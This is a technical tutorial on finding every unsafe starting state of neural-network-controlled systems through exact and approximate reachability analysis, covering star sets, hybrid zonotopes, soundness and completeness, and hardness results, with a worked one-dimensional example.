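# Finding all unsafe starting states with approximate reachability analysis of neural-network-controlled systems

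## What it means to find every unsafe starting state

Reachability analysis computes the states that a dynamical system can get into from a given set of starting states. Control theorists developed it for systems with conventional controllers, and since the late 2010s researchers have extended it to cars, aircraft and robots controlled by neural networks. Such a network usually learns by trial and error or by imitating an expert. Nobody has written down the rule it follows, and good test results don't show what happens from untested starting points.

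In *POLAR-Express*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) analyse a whole set of starting states rather than a single one because measurements of the state are uncertain and some systems may start anywhere within a region. They add that simulation from sampled starts cannot guarantee that no trajectory ends in a collision.

Most analyses determine only whether a system is safe. It is harder to find the complete set of starting states from which the system ends up somewhere unsafe. Computing that set exactly is rarely feasible, so analysts use a *reduced analysis*, which saves work by relaxing, merging, coarsening, replacing or sampling part of the exact computation. Only some of these reductions keep every unsafe starting state in the result. To tell which ones do, we must first define exactly what the result should contain.

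### The closed loop, one step at a time

The physical system is called the *plant*, and the neural network is its *controller*. At every step, the controller computes a control input from the plant's current state, and the plant moves to a new state under that input. Together they form a *closed loop*, because the controller's output affects the state it receives at the next step.

*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents a verification toolbox and tries it on an adaptive cruise control. One car follows another, and a neural network sets the rear car's acceleration ten times a second. The task is to verify whether the rear car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front suddenly brakes.

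The *initial set* contains all starting states the analysis covers. Here the front car starts 90 to 92 metres along the road at 20 to 30 metres per second, and the rear car starts 30 to 31 metres along it at 30 to 30.5 metres per second. The *unsafe set* contains the states the system must never enter. In this example, a state is unsafe if the gap between the cars is smaller than 10 metres plus the distance the rear car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. The *horizon* is the number of time steps over which the analyst checks safety, here 50. An *unsafe start*, or counterexample initial condition, is a state in the initial set whose trajectory enters the unsafe set within the horizon. The *unsafe start set* contains all unsafe starts.

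In symbols, let f be the plant and π the controller, so that the state x moves to f(x, π(x)). Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, fold the two into a single map, g(x) = f(x, π(x)). Write gᵗ for g applied t times, X₀ for the initial set, U for the unsafe set and T for the horizon. The unsafe start set is then

S = { x₀ in X₀ : gᵗ(x₀) lies in U for some t from 1 to T }.

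The *reachable set* at step t, written Rₜ, contains all states the closed loop can be in at that step, from any start in X₀. S is easy to confuse with Rₜ because both are sets in the same state space, but S contains only starting states. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) also defines a backward reachable set, which contains the starting states that lead to a given target set after t steps. If the target is U, S is the union of these backward reachable sets over all steps up to T, restricted to X₀.

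Small differences in the definition change which starts count as unsafe. The formula above begins at step 1, so a start is not unsafe merely because it lies in U before the controller has acted. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, let the unsafe set differ from step to step, and making it empty at step 0 gives the convention used here. They also let a disturbance push the plant at every step, so each start has many trajectories, and their safety condition is violated if even one enters the unsafe set. A plant in continuous time can also pass through the unsafe set between two readings of the state. An analysis that checks only the readings can therefore list every unsafe start under its own definition and still omit one that leads to a crash. To address this, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*,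 check the whole tube of states that the plant may visit before the controller acts again.

### A running example

We can check a system with one state variable by hand. Let the plant be x' = x + u, where x' is the next state and u is the control input, and let the controller be u = −2 ReLU(x). ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a common component of neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. If x is positive, the controller outputs −2x and the next state is −x. Otherwise, the controller outputs zero and the state does not change. In both cases the next state is −|x|, so if the starting states are the interval [−1, 1], the reachable set at step 1 is [−1, 0].

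*Unsafe set A* contains every state from −0.25 upwards. The next state, −|x|, is at least −0.25 exactly when |x| is at most 0.25, so the unsafe starts form the interval [−0.25, 0.25], of length 0.5. A start at 0.8 is in A at step 0, but it counts as safe because the controller then moves it to −0.8, which is outside A.

*Unsafe set B* contains every state at or below −0.7. The unsafe starting states for this set form two intervals, [−1, −0.7] and [0.7, 1], with a total length of 0.6.

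A longer horizon changes none of this, because after one step the state is −|x|, which is zero or negative, and the loop leaves such a state unchanged. Kresse and colleagues use the same kind of fact to certify controllers for an unlimited horizon. If the reachable set at some step lies inside the one before it, and nothing reached so far is unsafe, no later step can reach an unsafe state.

Finding every unsafe starting state is difficult for most systems. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann prove that, without a bound on the time horizon, it is undecidable whether any starting state reaches a target, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. This holds even with simple physics. In their proof, the plant only copies the control input into the state, and the network, applied repeatedly, simulates a general-purpose computer.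 Claims to have found every unsafe starting state are therefore normally limited to a finite horizon.

### Whether one exists, which one, and all of them

A tool may determine whether an unsafe starting state exists, produce an example of one, or find all of them. Descriptions of tools do not always make clear which of these they do.

An unsafe starting state exists exactly when the reachable set Rₜ overlaps the unsafe set at some step within the horizon. In the running example, [−1, 0] overlaps A, so at least one unsafe starting state exists, but the overlap does not show which starting states are unsafe. For instance, the system can reach −0.2 from a start at either −0.2 or 0.2.

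One simulation is enough to show that an unsafe start exists, provided the analyst picks the right point. For A, running the loop from 0.1 is enough. Searching for such a point is called falsification. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) class it among the methods with weaker guarantees than verification. It is good at finding bugs, but when it finds none, an unsafe start may still exist.

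Neither an "unsafe" verdict nor a single counterexample shows how much of the starting set is unsafe, or where the unsafe states are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes two hypothetical networks that a verifier has declared unsafe, one that fails only in a small area around the counterexample and one that fails in many places. Unsafe sets A and B are a one-dimensional example. Both give the verdict "unsafe", and the counterexamples 0.1 and 0.9 do not show that A is one block in the middle and B is two blocks at the ends.

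*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) extends the yes-or-no question to counting the inputs that violate a requirement, or measuring their volume when the inputs are continuous. This would give 25% of the initial set for A and 30% for B. These figures are useful for estimating risk, but the analyst still does not know which starting states to avoid.

Only the full set of unsafe starting states answers that question, and it is hard to compute. Marzari and colleagues show that enumerating such a set for a neural network is at least as hard as counting its members, which is #P-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient exact algorithm. Their result concerns a network on its own, but that problem is a special case of the closed-loop problem, in which the plant copies the network's output and the loop runs for one step. Adding a plant therefore does not make the general case easier.

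### Sound, complete for the verdict, complete for the set

Papers on verification describe their tools as "sound" and "complete". *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) calls a solver sound if a property holds whenever the solver reports that it does, and complete if the solver never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. For a closed loop, a verifier is *sound* if its answer "safe" is always right. It is *complete for the verdict* if it never answers "unknown" and reports that an unsafe starting state exists only when one does.

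Neither definition refers to the unsafe start set, so describing how well an analysis finds that set takes separate terms. An analysis is *complete for the set* if its output contains every unsafe start, and *exact* if its output contains every unsafe start and nothing else.

A tool can have any one of these properties without the others, as the following six show. Some of them are deliberately crude.

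| What the tool does | Sound | Complete for the verdict | Complete for the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encloses the reachable states; prints "safe" if the enclosure misses the unsafe set, otherwise "unknown" | yes | no | no |
| Simulates 1,000 random starts; prints "unsafe" if one fails, otherwise "safe" | no | yes | no |
| Outputs a region containing all unsafe starts, but prints "safe" whenever the region is very small, otherwise "unknown" | no | no | yes |
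| Searches exhaustively and stops at the first real unsafe start; prints "safe" if there is none | yes | yes | no |
| Outputs a region containing all unsafe starts; prints "safe" only if the region is empty, otherwise "unknown" | yes | no | yes |
| Computes the unsafe start set exactly | yes | yes | yes |

Random simulation gets a "yes" for the verdict because it always returns an answer and never raises a false alarm, which is all that this definition of completeness requires. It is unsound, however, because its "safe" verdict may be wrong. The tool that ignores very small regions produces a trustworthy region but an untrustworthy verdict, because it uses different rules for the two.

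The exhaustive search matters most in practice. Branch-and-bound verifiers split a problem into parts until they can settle each one. Akinwande and colleagues describe how these verifiers refute a property as soon as one part yields a counterexample. Such a verifier is "sound and complete" in the literature's usual sense, but given unsafe set A, it may return the start 0.1 and stop without reporting the rest of the interval.

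Papers define soundness and completeness differently. In *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), a sound tool produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and a complete tool always produces one or the other in finite time. Random simulation is neither sound nor complete under these definitions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier complete if it recognises every true property as true, so a program that always prints "safe" would count as complete. Tran and colleagues call their exact method "sound and complete" and also use it to construct a complete set of counterexamples, which is a different and stronger result.

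Their measurements indicate what a tool loses when it is sound but not complete for the verdict. On one property of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, analysed without a plant, the exact method settled every case, finding 42 networks safe and three unsafe. An approximate method using star sets (a centre plus weighted basis vectors, with linear constraints on the weights) proved 29 networks safe and left 16 undecided, 13 of which were safe. A coarser method using zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes, proved only two networks safe.

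Completeness can also depend on how long the computation runs. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) proves that a "safe" answer from its tool, DeepNNC, is correct even if the user interrupts the computation, but the tool is complete only as the estimation error goes to zero.

### Outer and inner approximations

An *outer approximation* of a set is a computed set that contains all of it and possibly more. An *inner approximation* lies wholly inside the true set and may miss part of it. An outer approximation of the unsafe starting states therefore includes every unsafe start but may also include safe ones, while an inner approximation includes only unsafe starts but may miss some.

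Suppose that for unsafe set A one analysis returns the outer approximation [−0.4, 0.4] and another returns the inner approximation [−0.2, 0.1]. The true set is [−0.25, 0.25]. The outer interval includes 0.3, from which the system moves to −0.3 and stays safe. Such a start is a *spurious counterexample* because the analysis flags it although its real trajectory is safe. The inner interval has no spurious members, but it leaves out 0.2, which is unsafe. The starts inside the outer approximation but outside the inner one form the *undecided region*. Its total length here is 0.5, with unsafe starts covering a length of 0.2 and safe starts covering 0.3. An analyst who has only the two approximations cannot tell which starts in this region are unsafe.

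An approximation's size matters as well as containment. The whole initial set is always an outer approximation of the unsafe start set, and the empty set is always an inner one, but these approximations are useless even though they are correct. A list of a thousand simulated failures is also an inner approximation, but its total length is zero.

An outer approximation of the *reachable* set gives less information than an outer approximation of the unsafe starts. Suppose a tool encloses the next states of the running example in [−1, 0.2], when they actually fill [−1, 0]. If the unsafe set were everything from 0.1 upwards, the system would be safe, but the tool could not certify it because the enclosure would overlap the unsafe set. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) gives this as a reason for wanting tight enclosures. The tool also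 could not rule out any start as unsafe, because the enclosure does not link reached states to the starts they came from. Without that link, or a separate analysis of smaller groups of starts, the only outer approximation it could give of the unsafe start set is the whole initial set.

A region contains every unsafe starting state exactly when the rest of the initial set contains none. Claiming that the region is complete therefore means claiming that every starting state outside it is "safe".

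### Who needs which answer

To repair a controller, a designer needs to know where it fails, preferably everywhere. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, point out that a network may fail over several continuous regions, so correcting it at individual counterexamples guarantees little. They compute the exact unsafe input regions and add them to the training data.

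The designer also needs to know which starts already work. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) describes a care robot that reaches the patient's bed in time from everywhere except the kitchen. Repairing its behaviour in the kitchen may spoil its behaviour in the living room. The paper's method protects the regions that a sound verifier has passed and tries to repair those in which a sampled start fails. It repaired 81.4% of the broken regions for an underwater vehicle and 23.5% for a standard exercise in which a car must climb a hill. A region that fails verification but whose sampled starts all succeed belongs to neither group, and is undecided in the sense above.

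The unsafe start set depends on the controller, and a better controller may shrink it. In the running example, the start 0.9 is unsafe for unsafe set B, but a controller that chose u = −0.9 would bring the state to zero, well clear of B. By contrast, Kresse and colleagues work with a *losing set*, the states from which no choice of actions can avoid a later violation.

An outer approximation suits an operator who wants to restrict how a system is used. Forbidding every start inside it rules out all the unsafe ones, and the only drawback is that some safe starts are forbidden too. In the cruise-control study, Tran and colleagues found the system unsafe when the front car started below 27 metres per second, and verified it as safe for starts between 29 and 30. An operator could act on these results, but only as far as the model of the plant is accurate. When Tran and colleagues added a small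 friction term to the model, they found the system unsafe at every speed they tested.

The unsafe set can change too. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies obstacles that appear after deployment and can invalidate an earlier safety certificate. In the running example, an operator who has guarded against A allows all starts with |x| above 0.25. If B then becomes unsafe, the operator has already allowed every start that leads to B, and the safe range shrinks from a length of 1.5 to 0.9.

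A certifier depends above all on soundness, which is hard to test from outside because a wrong "safe" can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes SoundnessBench, a benchmark in which every task has a counterexample, some of them deliberately hard for standard search methods to find. A verifier that reports "safe" on any of these tasks probably has a bug. An applicant may concede that some starts are unsafe and offer to exclude a region around them. The certifier can refuse if there is even one real counterexample outside that region. To approve, it needs a sound "safe" for all the remaining starts, which it can get by running a separate verifier on them, without repeating the computation that produced the region.

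## When the exact set can be computed, and what it costs

An exact analysis is the standard for judging any reduced one. It is possible for many neural-network controllers because a ReLU neuron has only two modes: it either passes its input on or outputs zero. When the mode of every neuron is fixed, the whole network is a linear function. An exact analysis therefore groups the starting states by their pattern of modes and uses linear algebra within each group.

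### Star sets

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, do the sorting with star sets. A star set has a centre c, basis vectors v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints on the weights α₁ to αₘ. It contains all states

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where the weights satisfy Cα ≤ d.

Every bounded convex region with flat faces, such as a box, can take this form.

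Each layer of a network begins with an affine map, which multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector b. Applying this map to a star gives a new star with centre Wc + b, basis vectors Wv₁ to Wvₘ, and the same constraints on the weights.

Cutting a star with a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, leaves the centre and the basis vectors unchanged but adds a constraint on the weights. If the half-space is Hx ≤ g and V is the matrix of basis vectors, substituting c + Vα for x gives HVα ≤ g − Hc.

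A ReLU neuron needs both operations. The algorithm cuts the star where the neuron's input changes sign. ReLU leaves the positive side unchanged and sets one coordinate to zero on the negative side, which is another affine map. The algorithm then handles the two resulting stars separately. To avoid needless cuts, it first computes the range of the neuron's input by linear programming and cuts only if the range includes both signs.

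Suppose the star is a square with corners at (±1, ±1), and the neuron acts on the first coordinate. The right half of the square stays as it is, while the left half collapses onto a vertical line segment. All points in the collapsed piece have the same first coordinate, but the piece's weights still fill half of the original square and record where each point came from.

### Reading the unsafe starts off the constraints

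In a closed loop with a linear plant, the next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the current state and u the control input. An analyst who knows only the set of possible states and the set of possible inputs must allow for every pairing of the two. In the running example, the states fill [−1, 1] and the inputs fill [−2, 0], so x + u might be anywhere in [−3, 1], although the loop actually reaches only [−1, 0].

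Star sets avoid this error because the control set and the state set share the same weights. Let the state star have centre c and basis V, and let one piece of the control set have centre c′ and basis V′. The next states for that piece then form a star with centre Ac + Bc′, basis AV + BV′ and the same constraints as the control piece. Those constraints include the ones on the state star, and are met by exactly the states for which the network produces this piece. Tran and colleagues prove by induction that the reachable sets are exact at every step.

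The emergency-brake case study needs this link for both of its networks. One network chooses the braking force, and the other converts that force and the car's speed into an acceleration. Older methods based on intervals and polyhedra lost the connection between force and speed, and their errors grew very large after two time steps.

Because the exact operations never introduce a new weight, the α that gives the state at step t also gives the starting state, x₀ = c₀ + V₀α. To find the unsafe starts, the analyst intersects every piece at every step with the unsafe set and applies the resulting constraints on α to the original centre and basis. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues prove in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* that, for a single pass through a network, this procedure yields all the violating inputs and no others. The same argument applies to the closed loop,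 since each further step only maps and cuts stars.

In the running example, the initial set [−1, 1] is a star with centre 0, one basis vector equal to 1, and the constraint −1 ≤ α ≤ 1, so the starting state is α. The single neuron splits the star at zero.

| | Positive piece | Negative piece |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 | −1 ≤ α ≤ 0 |
| Control input | −2α | 0 |
| Next state | −α | α |
| In unsafe set A (−0.25 and above) if | α ≤ 0.25 | α ≥ −0.25 |
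| In unsafe set B (−0.7 and below) if | α ≥ 0.7 | α ≤ −0.7 |

Joining the two pieces gives [−0.25, 0.25] for A, and [−1, −0.7] together with [0.7, 1] for B. These are the sets we found by hand. Both pieces cover the same next states, from −1 to 0, and only the weights distinguish them. A second step would not create more pieces, because the neuron splits off positive states and neither piece contains any.

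The pieces do not depend on the unsafe set, so the analyst can compute them once and test A, B or any other unsafe set against them.

### What the method assumes

The plant must be linear and move in discrete steps, because a curved map would bend the flat faces of a star. For nonlinear plants, Tran and colleagues use an existing reachability tool to enclose the plant's motion between two control decisions. The network's part of the calculation remains exact, but the overall result is an outer approximation. A plant that switches between several linear modes is less of a problem. Schilling and Zimmermann point out that a ReLU network turns a region with flat faces into finitely many such regions. They add that an exact step-by-step search works for any plant that also turns each such region into finitely many others.

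The exact set can be computed only if the network is piecewise linear. This rules out smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, but it allows limits on the control input, which most real actuators have. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, write these limits as two extra ReLU layers, with no loss of accuracy. One layer caps the input u at a maximum M by computing M − ReLU(M − u), and the other imposes the minimum in the same way.

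The initial set and the unsafe set need flat faces too. In the emergency-brake study, the car is unsafe if its time to collision is too short, and time to collision is a nonlinear function of distance, speed and acceleration. Even with exact reachable sets, Tran and colleagues could only bound it by an interval, so their check returns "safe" or "uncertain". They also did not trace unsafe states back to their starts, which they considered generally intractable. To find the safe starting speeds, they raised the upper speed limit in small increments until the check no longer returned "safe".

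Finally, the horizon must be finite.

### Hybrid zonotopes

Star sets produce a growing list of pieces. A hybrid zonotope stores such a list as a single set. An ordinary zonotope consists of a centre plus a sum of vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope also has generators whose weights may only be −1 or 1, and linear equations tie all the weights together:

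z = c + Gᶜξᶜ + Gᵇξᵇ, where Aᶜξᶜ + Aᵇξᵇ = b.

The entries of ξᶜ are the continuous weights and those of ξᵇ are the binary weights. Each choice of binary weights gives one convex piece, which may be empty, so n binary weights can describe up to 2ⁿ pieces.

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, used hybrid zonotopes to compute exact forward reachable sets. They split the set at each neuron, as the star method does, and then merged the halves into one hybrid zonotope. Each merge copied most of the set's description, so in the worst case the description grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

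A year later, Zhang and colleagues removed this growth by describing the network's *graph*, the set of all pairs (x, u) in which u is the controller's output for x. The graph of one ReLU consists of two line segments, and a binary weight specifies which one applies. Each hidden neuron adds one binary weight, six continuous weights and five equations, so a network with 300 hidden neurons needs 300 binary weights for each time step.

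The graph gives the backward set in closed form. A state x leads to the target set T in one step if some pair (x, u) in the graph satisfies Ax + Bu ∈ T. The method combines the equations for the graph and for T with equations that set Ax + Bu equal to a point of T, then keeps only the x part of the result. This is again a hybrid zonotope, so it can serve as the target for the preceding step. Repeating the calculation once for each step of the horizon, with the unsafe set as the first target, gives all the exact backward sets. Their overlap with the initial set is the unsafe start set.

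In the running example, the controller's graph has one segment from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and another from (0, 0) to (1, −2). On the first segment x + u equals x, and on the second it equals −x. The starting states that satisfy x + u ≥ −0.25 run from −0.25 to 0 on the first segment and from 0 to 0.25 on the second, as before.

The computed set is complete only if the user sets some bounds wide enough. Each backward step keeps only states inside a fixed region, so the method misses the start of any trajectory that leaves the region and later returns to hit the target. The method also represents each ReLU's graph over a limited range, which must cover every input the neuron can receive. In an example with a double integrator, a standard model of an object pushed along a line, Zhang and colleagues started from positions between −1.25 and 0.25 but used a region extending from −40 to 40.

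The exact method decides whether any unsafe start exists by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables may take only whole-number values. The program drops the rule that continuous weights lie between −1 and 1, and minimises the largest continuous weight over the points shared by the initial set and the backward set. The loop is safe if, at every step of the horizon, this minimum exceeds 1 or no shared point exists. Otherwise there is an unsafe start. The test is therefore sound and complete for the verdict.

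For the double integrator, with 15 hidden neurons and five steps, building the backward sets took 0.007 seconds and solving the programs took 0.56 seconds, 80 times as long. The exact sets proved the loop safe, whereas two approximate backward methods raised a false alarm. The difference in times is typical of hybrid zonotopes, which take little time to build but much longer to query.

A hybrid zonotope can describe every unsafe start exactly without showing where the unsafe regions are, just as an equation describes its solutions before anyone has solved it. A solver can use the description to find, for example, the highest speed among the unsafe starts, but listing the regions requires a search through the combinations of binary weights. In a pendulum example with a 12-neuron network, the backward set for five steps has 60 binary weights and so about 10¹⁸ combinations. Only 31 of them satisfy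 the equations, and the set consists of 31 convex regions.

Zhang and colleagues computed 50 backward sets for this pendulum in 0.89 seconds, while an earlier exact method took 70 seconds to compute the same sets. The actual speedup may be smaller if the 0.89 seconds covers only computing the compact description and not extracting the regions.

### How many pieces there are in practice

In the worst case, every neuron splits every star, so a network with N neurons produces 2ᴺ stars, each with up to N additional constraints. In a closed loop, the stars can split again at every step, so the bound for T steps is 2ᴺᵀ stars.

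The actual number of stars is usually far below the worst case, because a neuron splits a star only if the neuron's input takes both signs within it. The 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks mentioned earlier, known as ACAS Xu, have 300 hidden neurons each, so the worst case for each network is about 10⁹⁰ stars. For one network and one set of inputs, Tran and colleagues found 421 stars.

They then tested a property that this network violates. Of the 421 stars, 60 reached the unsafe region. Once the reachable set was available, assembling the complete set of violating inputs from those 60 took 0.99 seconds. In 2019, they knew of no other method that could construct such a set. The result covers only single decisions by a network. It does not identify the starting positions from which two aircraft would eventually collide, because the analysis did not include a plant.

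The same experiments compared the exact star method with Reluplex, a 2017 verifier that combines logical search with linear arithmetic. Over 17 combinations of network and property, the star method was on average 19 times faster, but it ran on 90 processor cores, while Reluplex did not use parallel processing. In the one case also timed on a single core, the star method took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653. With ten cores, the star method took 80 seconds. Its advantage came largely from processing separate stars in parallel. The property held in all 17 cases, so the comparison does not show how the two methods differ on unsafe networks.

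The number of neurons alone is a poor predictor of how much time and memory the computation needs. Tran and colleagues tested networks that classify images of handwritten digits, letting every pixel of a given image vary slightly. For a network with only 140 neurons, fewer than half as many as an ACAS Xu network, the computation ran out of memory once each pixel could vary by more than 0.0058. For four larger networks, it exceeded the one-hour time limit. These networks have 784 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu, and a set that extends in hundreds of directions crosses many more of the boundaries at which neurons switch.

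In a closed loop, the number of stars also grows with time. In the emergency-brake study, it grew over the 50 steps, and by the end the exact analysis took about eight times as long as an approximate one.

### Limits that a better algorithm cannot remove

Some of this difficulty is inherent in the problem. The simplest version is to decide whether any input in a given region makes a ReLU network's output fall in another given region. According to Schilling and Zimmermann, Katz and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange later repaired flaws in the proof, which mainly concerned how real numbers are represented. The result is for a single pass through the network, and it assumes that both regions have flat faces.

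NP-completeness means that a positive answer is easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every case. Given the mode of every neuron, linear programming quickly determines whether a suitable input exists, but there may be exponentially many combinations of modes to try. Checking a closed loop with a linear plant over a fixed horizon of T steps is the same kind of problem, because we can chain T copies of the controller and the plant into one network T times as deep.

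Counting the unsafe inputs is harder still. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* proves that this counting problem is #P-complete when the inputs lie on a finite grid, such as the numbers a computer can represent. The proof turns a logical formula into a network so that each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one unsafe input. Counting the unsafe inputs would therefore count the solutions, which is itself #P-complete.

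The paper also tests an exact counter. It uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains any violation, and then whether it contains any safe point. If the box contains both, the counter halves it and repeats the checks on each half. This took three to four hours for networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons. It did not finish within 24 hours for networks with five inputs or for the ACAS Xu networks tested.

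This result is consistent with the 0.99 seconds above because the two methods divide the inputs differently. The edge of an unsafe region usually runs at an angle to the sides of a box, so a method that works with boxes needs a great many small ones to follow it. A star can have a slanted face and follow the edge exactly. The properties and the hardware also differed, so the times do not measure how much of the gap is due to shape. Hardness results concern the worst case, so a good representation can still do well on a particular network.

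### Without a time limit

Without a horizon, the problem is undecidable, as noted earlier. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this using simple programs with two counters. Each line of such a program adds one to a counter, subtracts one from it, or jumps to another line if the counter is zero. The program's state consists of the current line number and the two counter values. They construct a ReLU network that computes the next state from the current one, so the closed loop runs the program one instruction at a time. The loop reaches the target, which is the program's final line, exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop.

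The network needs only six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and a version with more inputs and outputs needs only one hidden layer. The initial set is a single state. Checking one starting state over any finite horizon takes just one simulation, so the difficulty comes entirely from the unlimited number of steps.

The counters in this proof can grow without limit, unlike the speed of a car. But undecidability remains even when the numbers are bounded. Schilling and Zimmermann cite an older result by Siegelmann and Sontag, who proved it for networks whose neurons never output more than 1. Limiting the precision of the numbers does make the problem decidable in principle, because a state stored in a fixed number of bits has finitely many values, so the loop must eventually repeat a state.

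For a large class of plants, including linear ones and those that switch between linear modes, Schilling and Zimmermann show that the problem is *semi-decidable*. An algorithm can check horizon 0, then 1, then 2 and so on. It will find an unsafe start after finitely many rounds if one exists, but may run forever if none does. They prove this by writing real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and representing the network and the plant with automata, simple machines that read such strings.

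The unsafe start set for any finite horizon is therefore an inner approximation of the set for unlimited time, and extending the horizon can only add starts. No general procedure can determine when all unsafe starts have been found, although in some systems, such as the running example, an extra argument shows that extending the horizon further adds none.

### Exact analysis in 2026

The closed-loop examples so far (the emergency brake, the pendulum and the double integrator) have only two state variables each. Competition results give little evidence of whether exact methods can now handle much larger systems, because VNN-COMP scores verifiers on their verdicts. A single counterexample is enough to show that a property fails, so verifiers don't have to compute the full set of counterexamples.

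In 2026, Zhang and Xu extended hybrid zonotopes to recurrent networks, which keep a memory from one step to the next. They used one such network as the controller and another as a model of the plant. This allows for nonlinear plants, but the results are exact only for the learned model. If the model differs from the real plant, the computed unsafe starting states may differ from the real ones.

Their method computes the set of all pairs (x₁, xₜ) in which x₁ is a starting state and xₜ is the state it reaches at step t. In the running example, the pairs of starts and next states form an upside-down V, which rises from (−1, −1) to (0, 0) and falls to (1, −1). The unsafe starts for A are those whose next state is at or above −0.25, and the unsafe starts for B are those whose next state is at or below −0.7. The same pairs give the forward reachable set, so the analyst does not need a separate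 calculation for each direction.

Only neurons whose input can take both signs need a binary weight. Each adds one, along with four continuous weights and three equations, somewhat fewer than in the 2023 method. Finding the exact input range would require solving two mixed-integer programs per neuron, so Zhang and Xu use a fast method called CROWN that may overestimate the range. An overestimate can add unnecessary binary weights, but the final set is still exact.

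The user can also cap the number of binary weights. If the cap is at least as high as the number of neurons that need one, the analysis is exact. With a lower cap, the method keeps the exact description for the neurons where it estimates that simplification would add the most error. For each of the others, it replaces the two line segments of the ReLU's graph with the triangle they span. Lowering the cap can enlarge the computed set of unsafe starting states, but it never removes a state that is actually unsafe.

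## Which reductions keep every unsafe start and which lose some

An exact analysis can produce more pieces than a computer can handle. The analyst must then simplify, for instance by relaxing some neurons or by replacing many pieces with one box. A "safe" verdict remains trustworthy after either simplification, but the two have very different effects on the set of unsafe starts. To see why, we follow pairs of starting and later states.

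### The containment result

Let Gₜ be the set of all real pairs (x₀, xₜ), in which x₀ is a start in X₀ and xₜ is the state it leads to at step t. A reduced analysis computes a different set of pairs, Ĝₜ. It *links* x₀ to a state y at step t if Ĝₜ contains (x₀, y), and it *flags* x₀ if it links x₀ to an unsafe state at any step. The flagged starts are

Ŝ = { x₀ in X₀ : Ĝₜ contains (x₀, y) for some y in U and some t from 1 to T }.

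If Ĝₜ contains Gₜ at every step up to T, then Ŝ contains every unsafe start. This is because the trajectory from any unsafe start x₀ reaches a state xₜ in U at some step t ≤ T. The system goes from x₀ to xₜ in t steps, so the pair (x₀, xₜ) is in Gₜ and therefore in Ĝₜ. Since xₜ is in U, the analysis includes x₀ in Ŝ.

Under the same condition, Ŝ is exact if and only if Ĝₜ links no safe start to an unsafe state. Ŝ contains every unsafe start, so it can differ from S only by including safe starts, and it includes exactly those that Ĝₜ links to an unsafe state.

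Ĝₜ can contain many false pairs and still give the exact answer, because a false pair changes the answer only if its start is safe and its later state lies in U.

Zhang and Xu prove the containment for their own relaxed analysis. Every operation in their algorithm is monotone, meaning that a larger input set never gives a smaller output set, so relaxing a neuron can only add pairs. The result is exact if no neurons are relaxed, but it can also be exact when some are, as the running example will show.

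Most tools build Ĝₜ by chaining single steps. The chain contains every real trajectory if each step covers all real moves from every state the loop can be in at that point. But if the analysis wrongly links a safe start to some state at step 1, it also links that start to everything that can follow from that state.

A tool that keeps only an enclosure of the reachable set treats every start as if it could reach every state in that enclosure, so it flags either all the starts or none.

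### Relaxing the neuron in the running example

The controller in the running example is u = −2 ReLU(x), and the true next state is −|x|. The triangle relaxation allows the neuron's output z to be any value between ReLU(x) and (x + 1)/2, the straight line joining the ends of ReLU's graph over [−1, 1]. The next state is x − 2z, which equals −|x| at the smallest z and −1 at the largest, so the relaxation allows any next state in [−1, −|x|].

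Unsafe set A contains every state at or above −0.25. The interval [−1, −|x|] overlaps A exactly when |x| is at most 0.25, so the analysis flags [−0.25, 0.25]. These are exactly the unsafe starts, even though the analysis includes many false pairs, such as the one linking 0 to −1. Unsafe set B contains every state at or below −0.7. Every start has a link to −1, so the analysis flags all of [−1, 1], although the starts between −0.7 and 0.7 are safe.

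Plain interval arithmetic gives a worse result because it uses one bound on the control input, [−2, 0], for all starts, and so links each start x to the whole interval [x − 2, x]. It flags [−0.25, 1] for A and again flags everything for B.

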